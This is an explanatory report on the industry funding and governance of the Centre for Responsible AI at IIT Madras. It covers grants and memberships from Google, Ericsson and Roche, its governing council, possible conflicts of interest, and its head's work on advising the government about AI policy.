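# Industry Partners and Funding of the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras

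## 2023: The centre opens with $1 million from Google

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) is a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public university in Chennai. Responsible AI covers methods for making AI systems fair, safe and explainable, and the rules that should govern their use. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor of computer science, heads both CeRAI and the university's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, which now houses the centre. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes it as a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre". "Virtual" seems to mean that it has no department of its own, since the academics CeRAI lists hold posts in computer science or in humanities and social sciences. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, lists its three research themes as making AI understandable, safe AI, and AI and society,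 and its projects include work on financial technology, endoscopy and legal AI. CeRAI also wants to become "the standard body in the country" for recommending guidelines and policies on AI. Its company funders, Google, Ericsson and Roche Diagnostics, are therefore funding a centre that aims to shape the rules for AI and already advises the government.

CeRAI grew out of the university's Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (RBCDSAI), which dates from 2017 and which Ravindran was then running. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, inaugurated CeRAI on 27 April 2023. Its first workshop, "Responsible AI for India", followed on 15 May. Abhishek Singh, the head of Digital India Corporation, a government company, told the participants that their discussions would help the government develop "our framework, our guidelines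 and our policies for responsible AI".

### Google's grant

Google promised the money before the centre opened. On 19 December 2022, the day of the company's annual Google for India event in New Delhi, its India head, Sanjay Gupta, announced "a grant of $1 million to the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras". *Google for India 2022* (Gupta, 2022) also includes a statement from Ravindran, who thanked Google for being "the first collaborator of the center". Five months later, in the press release for the first workshop, IIT Madras (2023) reported that Google "has contributed" the $1 million and called the company the first platinum consortium member. A consortium member is a company that joins the centre under an agreement, at a named tier.

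According to the same release, the centre would publish research papers, white papers and patents; build datasets (some of them specific to India), software and toolkits; train people who work with AI; and write recommendations for policymakers, sector by sector. Ravindran said that people need to be able to interpret a model's predictions in healthcare, manufacturing and banking, and called for research into "assurance and risk models", meaning ways to work out how far a given system can be relied on. V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, mentioned biased data and the leakage of collected data. The release describes Google's money as funding for the centre as a whole, not for any one project. The centre's aims are broad, and none concerns a Google product.

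The release repeated Gupta's statement from December that Google was "committed to sharing the best practices we have been developing since 2018" and was supporting the centre "to help build a foundation of fairness, interpretability, privacy, and security". Gupta presented the grant as part of a wider effort to spread Google's approach to responsible AI in India. This is an ordinary motive for corporate giving and is not evidence of a condition on the research, but it does mean that CeRAI's first funder already had a settled position on the subject the centre was going to study.

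Some press coverage called the grant an "investment". The Times of India's *Google grants $1 million to IIT-Madras AI research centre* (2022) reported "an investment of $1 million in the form of grants", and CeRAI's own website has a news item headlined *Google invests $1 mn in IIT Madras' new Centre for Responsible AI*. The word is wrong and could mislead, because an investor buys something that may pay a return, such as shares or a loan that earns interest. IIT Madras is a public institution with no shares to sell or profits to distribute, and nothing in the announcements suggests that it has to repay Google. Google's December announcement listed the IIT Madras money as a grant, separately from its plan to invest in early-stage Indian companies through its $10 billion India Digitisation Fund.

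A grant may bring a company goodwill, an early look at results, and contact with students and officials. The only conceivable financial return would come from the patents that IIT Madras listed among the centre's planned outputs. Neither the university nor Google has said publicly who would own them.

Neither the December announcement nor the May press release gives the funding's duration, any conditions on its use or a payment schedule. The phrase "has contributed" suggests that Google had already paid by May 2023, while the plural "grants" in the Times of India suggests more than one payment, but either could be loose wording. Gupta's sentence names IIT Madras, not CeRAI, as the recipient. That makes sense for a virtual centre, and it probably means that any written agreement is between Google and the university.

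### What a consortium membership buys

CeRAI does not appear to have published what a platinum member pays or receives. Its partner page for Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company that joined in September 2023, lists the tier but no price. The best available guide is the older consortium at RBCDSAI, the centre that launched CeRAI. That consortium began under the same head as CeRAI, but its prices and benefits may differ.

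That consortium started with two tiers, platinum and silver, as Analytics India Magazine's *IIT Madras Launches Industry Consortium To Support AI Industries* reported. Members at both levels got priority access to the centre's colloquia, workshops and other events, plus two half-day workshops on topics that they chose by vote from a list. Platinum members got three further things:

- a faculty member in their own field as a regular contact, whom they could consult about their plans
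- meetings with students, closed to others
- early access to publications, reports and datasets

The first platinum members were Indian companies in the Bosch and Wells Fargo groups, the IT firm Mindtree and the analytics firm Tredence. Kantar's analytics business joined as a silver member. Ravindran, then a Mindtree Faculty Fellow, said the consortium was a way to get research to industry partners quickly so that both sides could work on applying it. In its text on the launch, IIT Madras also offered members the chance of "new and significant revenue streams".

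Platinum membership costs ₹25 lakh (2.5 million rupees) a year plus goods and services tax, according to RBCDSAI's *Consortium Membership*. The benefits listed there are much the same as at the launch, with a plaque added. Members get access to the centre, but their only listed say in what it studies is a vote on workshop topics, and the benefits don't include a board seat.

How does Google's $1 million compare? On 15 May 2023, the day of the IIT Madras press release, the rupee closed at a provisional 82.33 to the dollar, as reported in Daily Excelsior's *Rupee falls 15 paise to close at 82.33 against US dollar*. The sum is then simple:

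$1,000,000 × 82.33 = ₹82.33 million

₹82.33 million ÷ ₹2.5 million a year ≈ 33 years

Google's contribution would have paid for about 33 years of platinum membership at the Robert Bosch Centre before tax, or about 28 years with tax at India's standard rate of 18 percent. The day chosen for the exchange rate hardly affects the result, because the dollar stayed between ₹81.74 and ₹82.80 all month, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exchange Rate of the Indian Rupee vis-à-vis the SDR, US Dollar* (2023). The fee is less certain, because the Robert Bosch Centre does not state when it set the price. If the fee was lower in 2023, Google's contribution would have paid for more years of membership.

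At another of its centres, TLC2, IIT Madras charges top-tier members ₹25 lakh a year for three years, so Google's $1 million would cover almost eleven such terms. IIT Delhi charges its platinum members ₹50 lakh a year, according to Careers360's *IIT Delhi launches industry membership programme to boost corporate partnerships*, and the same sum would cover more than sixteen years there.

It seems more likely that Google made a founding gift and received the platinum title in recognition of it than that CeRAI charges far more than its neighbours. If Google's money was a founding gift, the title is a poor guide to what anyone else has paid, and Ericsson's platinum title does not show that it also gave $1 million.

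The top tier on the TLC2 list also includes a seat on the centre's advisory board and a part in defining research priorities, so at least one IIT Madras centre offers companies a role in governance as part of a paid package. The Robert Bosch Centre's list offers no such role. By April 2024, CeRAI listed the director of Google Research India as a member of its governing council, but there is no public information on whether the seat came with Google's membership.

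### Collaborating organisations

Google was the only funder named in the May 2023 press release. IIT Madras also listed six organisations that would work with the centre but reported no payment from any of them. Some of their tasks were much more definite than others.

CeRAI's most extensive plans were with Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, whose responsible AI initiative would work with the centre on course material, training programmes and toolkits. With the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, CeRAI would develop a "participative AI framework". The release does not define the term, which presumably refers to involving the people an AI system affects. The Southern India Chamber of Commerce and Industry (SICCI) wanted help for its members in understanding what responsible AI would mean for them. TiE, a network of entrepreneurs, was to help mentor start-ups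 in the field.

The remaining two arrangements had little substance. CeRAI and the Christian Medical College in Vellore (CMC Vellore), a teaching hospital, would "explore areas of mutual interest". RIS, a think tank of India's foreign ministry, is listed without a task.

Unlike Google, a partner that gives no money cannot pressure the centre by threatening to withdraw funding. These bodies are still not neutral. Nasscom, SICCI and TiE all exist to serve businesses or the people who start them, so half of the launch partners brought a commercial point of view, whether or not they gave money. RIS was the only government body. Ravindran had told The Times of India in December 2022 that NITI Aayog, the government's main policy think tank, was interested in taking part, as were other large companies, but NITI Aayog was not among the six partners in May.

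### Google's support since the launch

Google does not appear to have announced a renewal of its CeRAI grant, or a second grant, by early December 2026. It has announced plenty of other work with Indian universities, including some at IIT Madras, and the money for that work could easily be mistaken for CeRAI funding.

The largest item came in December 2025, when Google promised $8 million from Google.org, its philanthropic arm, to four AI centres that the Indian government had set up (*Powering India’s AI Progress*, 2025). One of the four, the AI Centre of Excellence for Education, is at IIT Madras but is separate from CeRAI. Google gave no breakdown of the money, but an equal split would bring the education centre $2 million, twice what CeRAI received.

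Two further projects concern security. Adkins and Lobana (2025), in *Google’s Safety Charter for India’s AI-led Transformation*, described joint research with IIT Madras on post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The research was on anonymous tokens, which let users prove something online without revealing who they are. Google's *Building the safety foundations for India’s agentic future* (2026) mentioned a study with IIT Madras on cryptographic protections in firmware, the low-level software built into devices. Neither announcement gives a funding amount or mentions CeRAI.

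Google's most recent large grant to an Indian Institute of Technology went to IIT Kharagpur, not IIT Madras. Google committed $5 million in November 2026 to the Kharagpur institute, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, studied, according to The Pioneer's *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026). The money is for research on Indian languages, agriculture, materials science and education, and for training and infrastructure.

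The lack of news about CeRAI is some evidence that Google has not given it another gift as large as the one in 2022. Google's December 2025 announcement included a grant of only $50,000 to IIT Bombay, so the company would probably announce another $1 million. A smaller arrangement, such as a modest annual fee to keep the platinum membership, could easily have gone unnoticed, and so could late instalments of the original grant.

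## 2023 to 2026: Ericsson's membership and research on AI in telecom networks

Ericsson joined CeRAI on 25 September 2023, five months after the centre opened. It signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) on the IIT Madras campus that made it a platinum consortium member for five years. Ericsson (2023) announced that, under the MoU, its research arm "will support and participate in all research activities at CeRAI".

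Nobody seems to have published what Ericsson pays. The nearly identical releases from IIT Madras (2023) and Ericsson do not give a sum, and neither does IndiaAI's report of the deal. At the Robert Bosch Centre's price, five years of platinum membership would cost about $150,000 before tax, less than a sixth of Google's grant, though Ericsson may have paid extra for particular projects.

"Support" could mean money, staff time or both. "All research activities" probably means that Ericsson may join any project that interests it, rather than that it supports every one. None of the 25 titles on CeRAI's *Projects* page mentions telecoms or mobile networks, and a telecoms researcher would have little to add to the centre's work on endoscopy or Indian legal texts.

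### Why an equipment maker wants explainable AI

Ericsson sells equipment and software to mobile network operators. It expects AI to run much of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, without human direction. Operators take a large risk if they let software they cannot inspect run their networks, and Ericsson can sell them such software only if they are willing to accept that risk.

Ericsson explained its reasons in more detail in a white paper, *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026). One is the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on providers of higher-risk systems. Another is that network customers can buy a guaranteed level of service, with a penalty if the guarantee is missed, so a tool that predicts a failure and finds its cause saves money. A third is competition, since Ericsson expects its rivals to offer trustworthy AI as well.

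One example in the white paper is an AI system that saves energy in a customer's live network by deciding when antennas should be active. Before switching it on, engineers checked which measurements most affected its decisions. Afterwards they used a method that answers questions in ordinary language. They asked when the system activates an antenna, and the main condition in the answer was low data traffic on one layer of the network. According to Ericsson, these explanations persuaded the customer to move the system from a simulator to the real network. Ericsson is describing its own product, so this is weak evidence of how good the explanations were, but it shows why the company would pay for research on them.

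Ericsson also published a white paper with chapters on transparency and fairness, *Trustworthy AI* (2023), three months before it joined CeRAI. Like Google, it already had a position on responsible AI when it joined.

### How AI could divide a network's capacity

Suppose an ambulance is sending live video of a patient to a hospital through a mast that also serves a crowd watching videos on their phones. If the mast does not have enough capacity for everyone, who gets the worse picture?

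*Multi-agent reinforcement learning for intent-based service assurance in cellular networks* (Perepu, Martins and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for managing services that compete for network capacity. All four authors worked at Ericsson Research. The operator states a goal, called an intent, such as a quality score of at least 3 out of 5 for 75 percent of video users, and the software has to find a way to reach it. The test included three competing services: video calls, devices that need a very reliable and fast connection, and large numbers of simple connected devices.

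Each service has its own agents, which are programs trained by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a score and gradually learn which actions raise it. In each round, an agent makes one small change based on four numbers: the service's current quality, its target, the number of devices using it and a score for the whole network. Some agents move a service's priority up or down by one step on a scale of 1 to 100, while others raise or lower the maximum data rate of its devices, in bands half a megabit per second wide. The agents then take new measurements and repeat the process. Every five rounds, a simple supervisor program chooses which type of agent acts.

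Everything depends on the score, which has two parts:

service score = 1 − (distance between quality and target ÷ largest possible distance)

network score = sum of (weight × service score) over all services

With enough capacity, the agents can meet every target. When capacity runs short, the weights determine who loses. Equal weights spread the damage equally, and a higher weight protects one service at the expense of the rest. Take invented numbers for the ambulance, with a target of 4 out of 5 for both services and a largest possible distance of 4:

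| Outcome | Ambulance quality | Phone users' quality | Network score, equal weights | Network score, ambulance weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the ambulance | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Share the shortage | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

With equal weights, sharing the shortage scores higher, so well-trained agents working as designed will degrade the ambulance's picture. If the operator registers the ambulance as an ordinary video user, the agents will treat it like any other, because none of the four numbers they receive reflects that a patient's life may depend on the link. The operator therefore has to give the ambulance a higher weight beforehand.

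Ordinary users can also suffer, because a target for 75 percent of users guarantees nothing to the other quarter. The same people could fall into that quarter every day, for example because they live far from the mast, while the operator's screen shows that the network has met its goal. The formula also penalizes picture quality one point above the target as much as quality one point below it. This discourages a service from hoarding capacity, but a doctor would not consider the two equally bad. Perepu and colleagues ran their experiments on an emulator with only two base stations and four devices per service, so the agents may behave unpredictably in a city.

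Suppose the ambulance's picture freezes for half a minute and the hospital complains. The weight may have been too low, the operator may have registered the link wrongly, a measurement may have been faulty, or the agents may have learned poor behaviour. Each fault needs a different repair, and the operator could not tell which to make from a log of priority changes. A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, could help. If a higher priority would have kept the picture clear, the operator should check the weights and the training. If no action would have helped, the mast needs more capacity. People would still have to decide how much worse a picture phone users should accept for the ambulance's sake, but the explanation could help the operator see that it had made that decision.

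### The symposium and its four projects

Ericsson signed the MoU at a symposium called "Responsible AI for Networks of the Future". The company's participants included Magnus Frodigh, the global head of Ericsson Research; its heads of AI and of cloud systems; and Kaushik Dey, who leads its AI research in India and sits on CeRAI's governing council. The university's speakers included Ravindran, two other CeRAI academics and R. David Koilpillai, who holds a chair named after Qualcomm, another telecoms company.

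Ravindran expected many critical applications to run on phones and similar devices as 5G and 6G spread. The partners would therefore study how to explain an AI model's predictions and guarantee that the model performs well enough for its task. Frodigh mentioned trust, fairness and privacy.

Only one of the four projects that Ericsson's announcement describes was about networks. The other three were:

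- finding and reducing bias in large language models used in healthcare, with scoring methods based on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST
- participatory AI, which borrows ideas from town planning and forest rights so that people affected by a system can contribute to it or object
- working out when models based on attention, the mechanism behind most generative AI, are accurate but hard to interpret

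Ericsson probably did not commission any of these three projects. The announcement describes them as "current research activities" at CeRAI, and Ericsson became a member only that day. CeRAI had already announced its participatory work with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy in May. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024), the two organisations' paper on that work, acknowledges the Lal Family Foundation's funding for Vidhi's research, but this does not show who paid for CeRAI's share. CeRAI lists both the participatory project and the one on attention models without naming a funder. If Ericsson paid a membership fee into CeRAI's general budget, the money could still have helped to pay for them after September 2023.

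The network project, by contrast, seems to have come to CeRAI with Ericsson. Its description in the announcement closely follows the abstract of the 2022 paper by Perepu and colleagues, which came out eight months before CeRAI opened. The new part was an attempt to use explainability and causality (the study of which actions cause which results) to help the agents cope with unfamiliar situations.

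CeRAI has continued in that direction. Its *Explainable RL Using Causal Inference* describes a project on explaining how reinforcement learning agents behave after deployment, when real data may drift from their training data. One application is the tilt of 5G antennas, which affects how far a mast's signal reaches and how much it interferes with neighbouring masts. The other is intent management, the problem in the ambulance example. CeRAI lists no collaborators on the page, but Ericsson works on both problems. The choice of these applications is the clearest sign that Ericsson's membership may have influenced CeRAI's research.

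### Ericsson's India 6G programme

In October 2023, the month after the signing, Ericsson launched a research programme called India 6G, with a team at its research and development centre in Chennai, where IIT Madras is also based. The team works with Ericsson researchers in Sweden and the United States. Its projects range from radio hardware to low-energy networks, and two overlap with CeRAI's work: "Trustworthy, Explainable and bias-free AI algorithms" and autonomous agents for managing intents. Ericsson cited the CeRAI agreement as its most recent partnership with an Indian institute and said it was looking for more, so the centre is one partner in a much larger programme.

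Ericsson linked both the programme and the CeRAI agreement to Bharat 6G, the Indian government's plan for 6G networks. Frodigh called the partnership with CeRAI "aligned with" the government's vision. Nitin Bansal, the head of Ericsson India, said the same of the company's view of 6G and mentioned affordable communications and connectivity everywhere. Ericsson was then helping the operators Bharti Airtel and Jio build their 5G networks and presumably hopes to sell them 6G equipment too, so it has a commercial reason to present its research as a contribution to a national plan. Neither announcement mentions government funding or a government role in the CeRAI agreement.

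### One joint paper

Three years into the agreement, searches by author, affiliation and topic on arXiv, the main online archive for AI papers, and on the wider web found only one paper from 2024 to 2026 with authors from both CeRAI and Ericsson Research. Four of its authors, including Ravindran, are from CeRAI, and three, including Dey, are from Ericsson.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) asked how to explain a whole sequence of an agent's decisions. Most earlier methods explain one decision at a time. They point out that, for a self-driving car, the reason for choosing a route is more informative than the reason for braking at one junction.

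Their method first looks for the most important runs in a large collection. At each step of a run, it takes the agent's own estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. A wide gap between the best and worst action marks a moment when a mistake would be expensive. The method then multiplies the gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal:

importance of a step = (value of best action − value of worst action) × |value of current state ÷ value of final state|

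A run's importance is the average over all its steps. From the highest-ranked runs, the method picks the one with the best outcome and tests it by returning to each step in turn, forbidding the action the agent took, and letting the agent continue from there. If every alternative run ends worse than the original, the user can see why the agent took that course rather than another.

Clifford and colleagues tested the method on two standard exercises, neither involving a network. In LunarLander, where an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the top five runs chosen by the new measure earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five chosen by the older measure, which uses only the gap between actions, earned 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. Another variant the team tried came much closer, with a reward of 188 in 433 steps. In Acrobot, where an agent swings a jointed arm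 up to a target height, the improvement was tiny, with an average of 68.8 steps instead of 70. The detours there gave the method better support, because every detour from the run chosen by the new measure took longer than the original, while some detours from the older measure's choice were shorter.

This method may not help a network operator much yet. The experiments used runs collected during training, when an agent still makes many mistakes. An operator would want a fully trained agent in its network, but Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent produces runs of nearly equal quality, which offer less to explain. The method also relies on the agent's own estimates of value. If training had taught the agent to undervalue the ambulance's video, the ranking would contain the same error.

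A test on a simulated network would have been more informative. Other researchers ran one in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), which also used LunarLander but added a proprietary simulation of antenna tilt with seven base stations and 10,000 devices.

The paper by Clifford and colleagues appeared at a workshop of AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, according to CeRAI's *Devika Jay* page. One workshop paper is little output for a partnership for "joint research", although companies keep some results private or patent them, and the agreement has almost two years left. Ericsson also studies the same questions with other academic partners. Eight months after Ericsson joined CeRAI, Dey and Perepu published further work on intents, *Towards Adaptive IMFs* (2024), with researchers from IIT Kharagpur and the chip-design company Synopsys. In Sweden,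 an Ericsson scientist co-supervises a doctoral student at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology who works on explainable reinforcement learning for telecoms, according to KTH's *Franco Ruggeri* page.

The joint paper has no funding statement. Ericsson employed three of its authors, but it is unknown whether the company also paid for CeRAI's part of the work. CeRAI has since listed another project tagged telecommunications, on testing whether reinforcement learning agents are safe enough for critical infrastructure. The six team members it lists include two of the joint paper's CeRAI authors but nobody from Ericsson.

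## 2024 to 2026: Roche joins and funders sit on the governing council

Roche Diagnostics International became CeRAI's third company member in February 2025, when it signed an MoU and joined at the gold tier. The Swiss company develops in-vitro diagnostics, which are tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body, and software for the laboratories that run them. The partners held a symposium on responsible AI in healthcare at IIT Madras on 10 February.

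Neither the IIT Madras release (2025) nor CeRAI's *Roche* page gives a price or an end date for the membership, though the page still listed Roche as a gold member in November 2026. The Robert Bosch Centre has no comparable price because it has platinum and silver members but no gold ones. Gold presumably costs less than platinum. IIT Madras's construction-technology consortium, TLC2, charges ₹15 lakh a year for its middle tier, three-fifths of the top-tier price, but there is no evidence that CeRAI uses the same scale.

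Manu Dev, who works on analytics for in vitro diagnostics at Roche's software arm, called the deal a "framework agreement". Such agreements usually set general terms and leave the details of each project to a later contract. If this one does, Roche may pay more than the membership fee, and the project contracts may contain the terms that matter most for the research, such as who owns the results and who may publish them.

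### Research and services for Roche's own field

CeRAI and Roche plan joint research on "Analytics/ AI solutions as well as services for IVD diagnostics". It is unclear whether CeRAI would study services that Roche sells to laboratories or provide services to Roche. Either way, the work is close to the company's products. By contrast, Google's announcement did not tie its grant to a product, and only one of the four projects in Ericsson's announcement concerned networks.

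Adarsh Srivastava, from the same arm of Roche, expected CeRAI to help by "driving research, developing ethical frameworks", and mentioned bias and patient safety. Ravindran said that responsible AI needs close contact between AI scientists and experts in the field where the system will be used, and that Roche already had a research programme on ethical AI. CeRAI was already studying bias in medical uses of language models in 2023, before Roche joined.

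The Tamil newspaper Dinamalar reported that the collaboration would also include policy discussions and white papers. Neither is in the university's release, so one news report is the only source for this part of the plan. If the report is right, Roche will help write about AI in its own industry for a centre that recommends AI rules. Roche's staff know how laboratory software fails, and a white paper written without that knowledge could easily be unrealistic. But Roche would also gain from rules that its products already meet and its competitors' do not.

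An invented example shows where the interests of a centre and its funder could part. Suppose a CeRAI team tests an AI program that flags blood samples for signs of a disease. Of 1,000 patients who have the disease, 900 live in cities and 100 in villages. The program catches 95 percent of the city cases but only 60 percent of the village cases, perhaps because its training data came from large hospitals:

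(900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.60) ÷ 1,000 = 0.915

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 91.5 percent for a program that misses four in ten of the sick villagers. A centre for responsible AI ought to find and publish gaps like this. A manufacturer that was also a paying member might ask the centre to wait until the program was fixed, or to keep the result private. A short delay could be reasonable, because fixing the program also helps patients, but a long one would leave doctors relying on a test that misses some of their sick patients. Somebody at CeRAI would have to decide, and its governing council has general oversight of the centre.

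### From five members to eight

In April 2024, CeRAI appears to have had a five-member council, which its website listed by post, not by name. The director of IIT Madras was chairman, and the head of CeRAI was member-secretary. The other members were two of the university's deans and the director of Google Research India.

The count is slightly uncertain because the web page had no headings and continued with four more "members", all academics. They probably belonged to a separate advisory group. Indian committees usually list the member-secretary last, which suggests that the council's list ended with that post. One of the four academics, Ramayya Krishnan, was the dean of a college at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. In November 2025 he still appeared as a "member" on CeRAI's *Dean* page, but not on the council's own list.

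That list, on CeRAI's *Governing-Council* page, had eight names in both September and November 2025. It gives no posts, but CeRAI's profiles and the university's press release on Roche supply them:

| Council member | Post | Post on the April 2024 list? |
|---|---|---|
| V. Kamakoti (chairman) | Director, IIT Madras | Yes |
| Manu Santhanam | Dean of industrial consultancy and sponsored research, IIT Madras | Yes |
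| Raghunathan Rengaswamy | Dean of global engagement, IIT Madras | Yes |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Head of CeRAI | Yes |
| Hemant Pande | Chief executive of CeRAI | No |
| Manish Gupta | Director, Google Research India | Yes |
| Kaushik Dey | Head of AI research, Ericsson's research lab in India | No |
| Harish Iyer | Director of health research, digital innovation and AI, Gates Foundation | No |

The council kept seats for all five posts from 2024 and added three members, two of them from outside the university. Companies that fund CeRAI went from one seat in five (20 percent) to two in eight (25 percent). Counting Iyer, outsiders held three seats, and the university's share fell from 80 percent to 62.5 percent.

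How much these shares matter depends on how the council makes decisions. Under a simple majority rule, the five university members could pass anything they agreed on. A two-thirds rule would require six votes, so the three outsiders could block a decision together, but Google and Ericsson could not do so without Iyer. If the council works by consensus, as small committees often do, any member could hold up a decision.

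None of the three university members works for a funder, but they too have reasons to keep funders content. Santhanam is responsible for the university's research contracts with industry, and at the Roche symposium he spoke with pride about its growing number of patents and technology transfers. Pande previously ran ACM India, the Indian branch of a society for computer scientists, and CeRAI's *Hemant Pande* page credits him with "significantly increasing industry partnerships and funding" there. Ravindran has a centre to keep running.

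The council has no member from a patient group, a consumer organisation or a government department. Its only listed link to another Indian university is Manish Gupta, who also holds a chair at IIIT Bangalore, according to CeRAI's *Manish Gupta* page. Kamakoti has a government role as a member of the National Security Advisory Council, according to CeRAI's *V. Kamakoti* page, but he chairs CeRAI's council as director of the university.

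No full list from 2026 seems to be available. CeRAI still had a profile of Iyer as a member in February 2026 and one of Dey in June. Kamakoti was still director of IIT Madras in November, when he released CeRAI's paper on a "frugal AI" framework for India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026). In January 2026, the Wadhwani School (WSAI) listed all eight people and two others on its own *Governing-Council* page. But that page seems to combine the councils of several centres, so it doesn't show the size of CeRAI's.

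### What the council can decide

CeRAI does not appear to have published the council's powers. It is not known whether the council approves the budget, chooses projects or has any say over publication, or whether members must step aside when a decision affects their employers.

Without that information, the company seats are hard to judge. Dey's seat matters little if the council meets once a year to hear a progress report, but a good deal if it selects projects. Dey holds 20 international patents in reinforcement learning and autonomous agents, according to CeRAI's *Kaushik Dey* page, and CeRAI's work on explaining reinforcement learning is in the same field. If the council selects projects, he would be helping to choose research that his employer could use. He would also be one of the few members able to judge the quality of such projects, which is the usual argument for having industry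 researchers on a board.

Both platinum members have an employee on the council, while Roche, the gold member, has none. TLC2 sells seats with its top tier, but the evidence suggests that CeRAI does not automatically do the same. By April 2024 Ericsson had been a platinum member for at least six months, and its post was not on the list, though CeRAI may have been slow to update its website. Iyer has a seat, although there is no sign that the Gates Foundation is a consortium member at any tier. The council may have invited Dey and Manish Gupta for their expertise, because their employers were paying, or for both reasons.

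TLC2 also promises companies "increased representation before Government authorities", even at its cheapest tier of ₹5 lakh a year. RBCDSAI's list of benefits doesn't include this promise.

### The Gates Foundation's seat

The Gates Foundation seems to have a seat on the council without funding the centre. Two searches for its grants to IIT Madras found only one, of $543,635 over three years from October 2023. The grant's stated purpose, according to the foundation's *Indian Institute of Technology Madras* (2023) page, was to improve primary health care in Tamil Nadu and three other states, which is unrelated to AI. The searches did not cover the foundation's whole grants database, so it may have given CeRAI a grant under another description.

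The foundation has funded AI work elsewhere in India. In October 2024 it committed $1,808,811 over 23 months to a New Delhi organisation to strengthen the country's "domestic Artificial Intelligence (AI) ecosystem", according to the Gates Foundation's *Lords Education And Health Society* (2024) page. That is nearly twice Google's grant to CeRAI. If the foundation had given CeRAI a similar amount, it or CeRAI would probably have announced it.

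Iyer has other qualifications for the seat. His team supports AI governance and the National Digital Health Mission in India, and he manages partnerships with government research bodies, according to the Gates Foundation's *Harish Iyer* page. He studied chemical engineering at IIT Madras and once ran Shantha Biotech, a vaccine maker. His team also works on diagnostic technologies, so he may be the council member best able to question a project with Roche.

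A foundation that sells no AI products has less to gain from a favourable finding than Google or Ericsson does. It still has its own priorities, and a centre that hopes for a grant may take them into account. But because no grant is on record, Iyer's seat is weaker evidence of funder influence than the two company seats.

### Other private and public money

Google, Ericsson and Roche are the only companies known to have joined the consortium. CeRAI's *Collaborators* page also mentions joint work with Intel, GE, IBM Research and Microsoft Research, but this text was probably written for an older centre, most likely the Robert Bosch Centre. It describes a centre for data science and AI that had built up its partnerships "over the years", and it never mentions responsible AI. CeRAI was less than three years old when the text was on its website. Even for the older centre, the text describes collaboration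 but not payment.

Public money almost certainly supports CeRAI through salaries. The professors who lead its research hold posts in IIT Madras departments, and the university presumably pays them whether or not a company renews its membership. In April 2024, CeRAI also listed ten people with posts at the centre itself, including a postdoctoral researcher, a research scientist, a programme manager and a chief operating officer. Some, such as the two research advisers, may have been unpaid. Membership fees and Google's grant are a likely source of wages for the rest, because grants for single projects seldom cover a chief operating officer's salary. If so, losing a member could lead to job cuts at CeRAI, even if that member's fee was fairly small.

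Donations to the Wadhwani School, which is named after a donor, could also help CeRAI indirectly, for instance through shared offices or staff. This help would not appear as a grant to the centre.

Another possible source of funding is the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, which pays for research on responsible AI. The mission selected eight projects in one round, according to domain-b's *IndiaAI mission selects 8 projects to promote ethical AI*. One was a toolkit from Civic Data Labs that lets people take part in auditing algorithms, which is close to CeRAI's participatory work. Another was a framework for testing AI systems from Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university working with a government telecoms body. It is unclear whether CeRAI has received money from the mission. A grant would make the centre less dependent on companies, but it would come from an agency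 under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, so CeRAI would have a financial reason to avoid offending a ministry it hopes to influence.

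## 2025 to 2026: Advising the government with money from AI companies

MeitY also takes advice from CeRAI's head. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a committee chaired by Ravindran to draft national AI guidelines. On 5 November it released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (MeitY, 2025), which are not law. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who sat on the committee, described them in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (Matthan, 2025) as recommendations that the government can carry out as it sees fit. He also wrote that they were becoming the basis on which India would govern AI.

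Ravindran had worked on the Guidelines before he joined the July committee. In 2023, the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee that included Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma then wrote a draft, which MeitY published in January 2025. All three also sat on the July committee, which had to review more than 2,500 public comments on the draft they had worked on.

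### The centre's roles and Ravindran's own

Ravindran, rather than CeRAI, holds most of the government posts. According to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, he co-chaired a committee that suggested rules for AI in India's financial markets, chaired a national task force on AI and cybersecurity, and served on another task force on defence. BIS's *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* lists him as an alternate member for IIT Madras on the committee that sets India's AI standards. In February 2026 he joined a 40-member United Nations panel, according to Press Trust of India's *IIT Madras appoints B Ravindran to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

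The centre itself has mostly hosted and supported events. In December 2025, CeRAI and the IndiaAI Mission held a conclave in Chennai to prepare for the India AI Impact Summit. It included a closed meeting of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which Ravindran chaired, according to Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). CeRAI was one of several "knowledge partners" at the summit, which MeitY organised in New Delhi in February 2026. Ravindran moderated a conversation there with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about scientific discovery and the limits of current AI systems, according to DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit*.

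CeRAI may have two more advisory roles. The "Advisory" section of its website lists the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser and India's AI Safety Institute, but both pages are blank, and it is unclear what the centre does for either body. MeitY wants the institute, a government body, to test AI systems and draft standards. The Guidelines suggest that the institute could work as a hub with outside partners, and CeRAI may be one of them.

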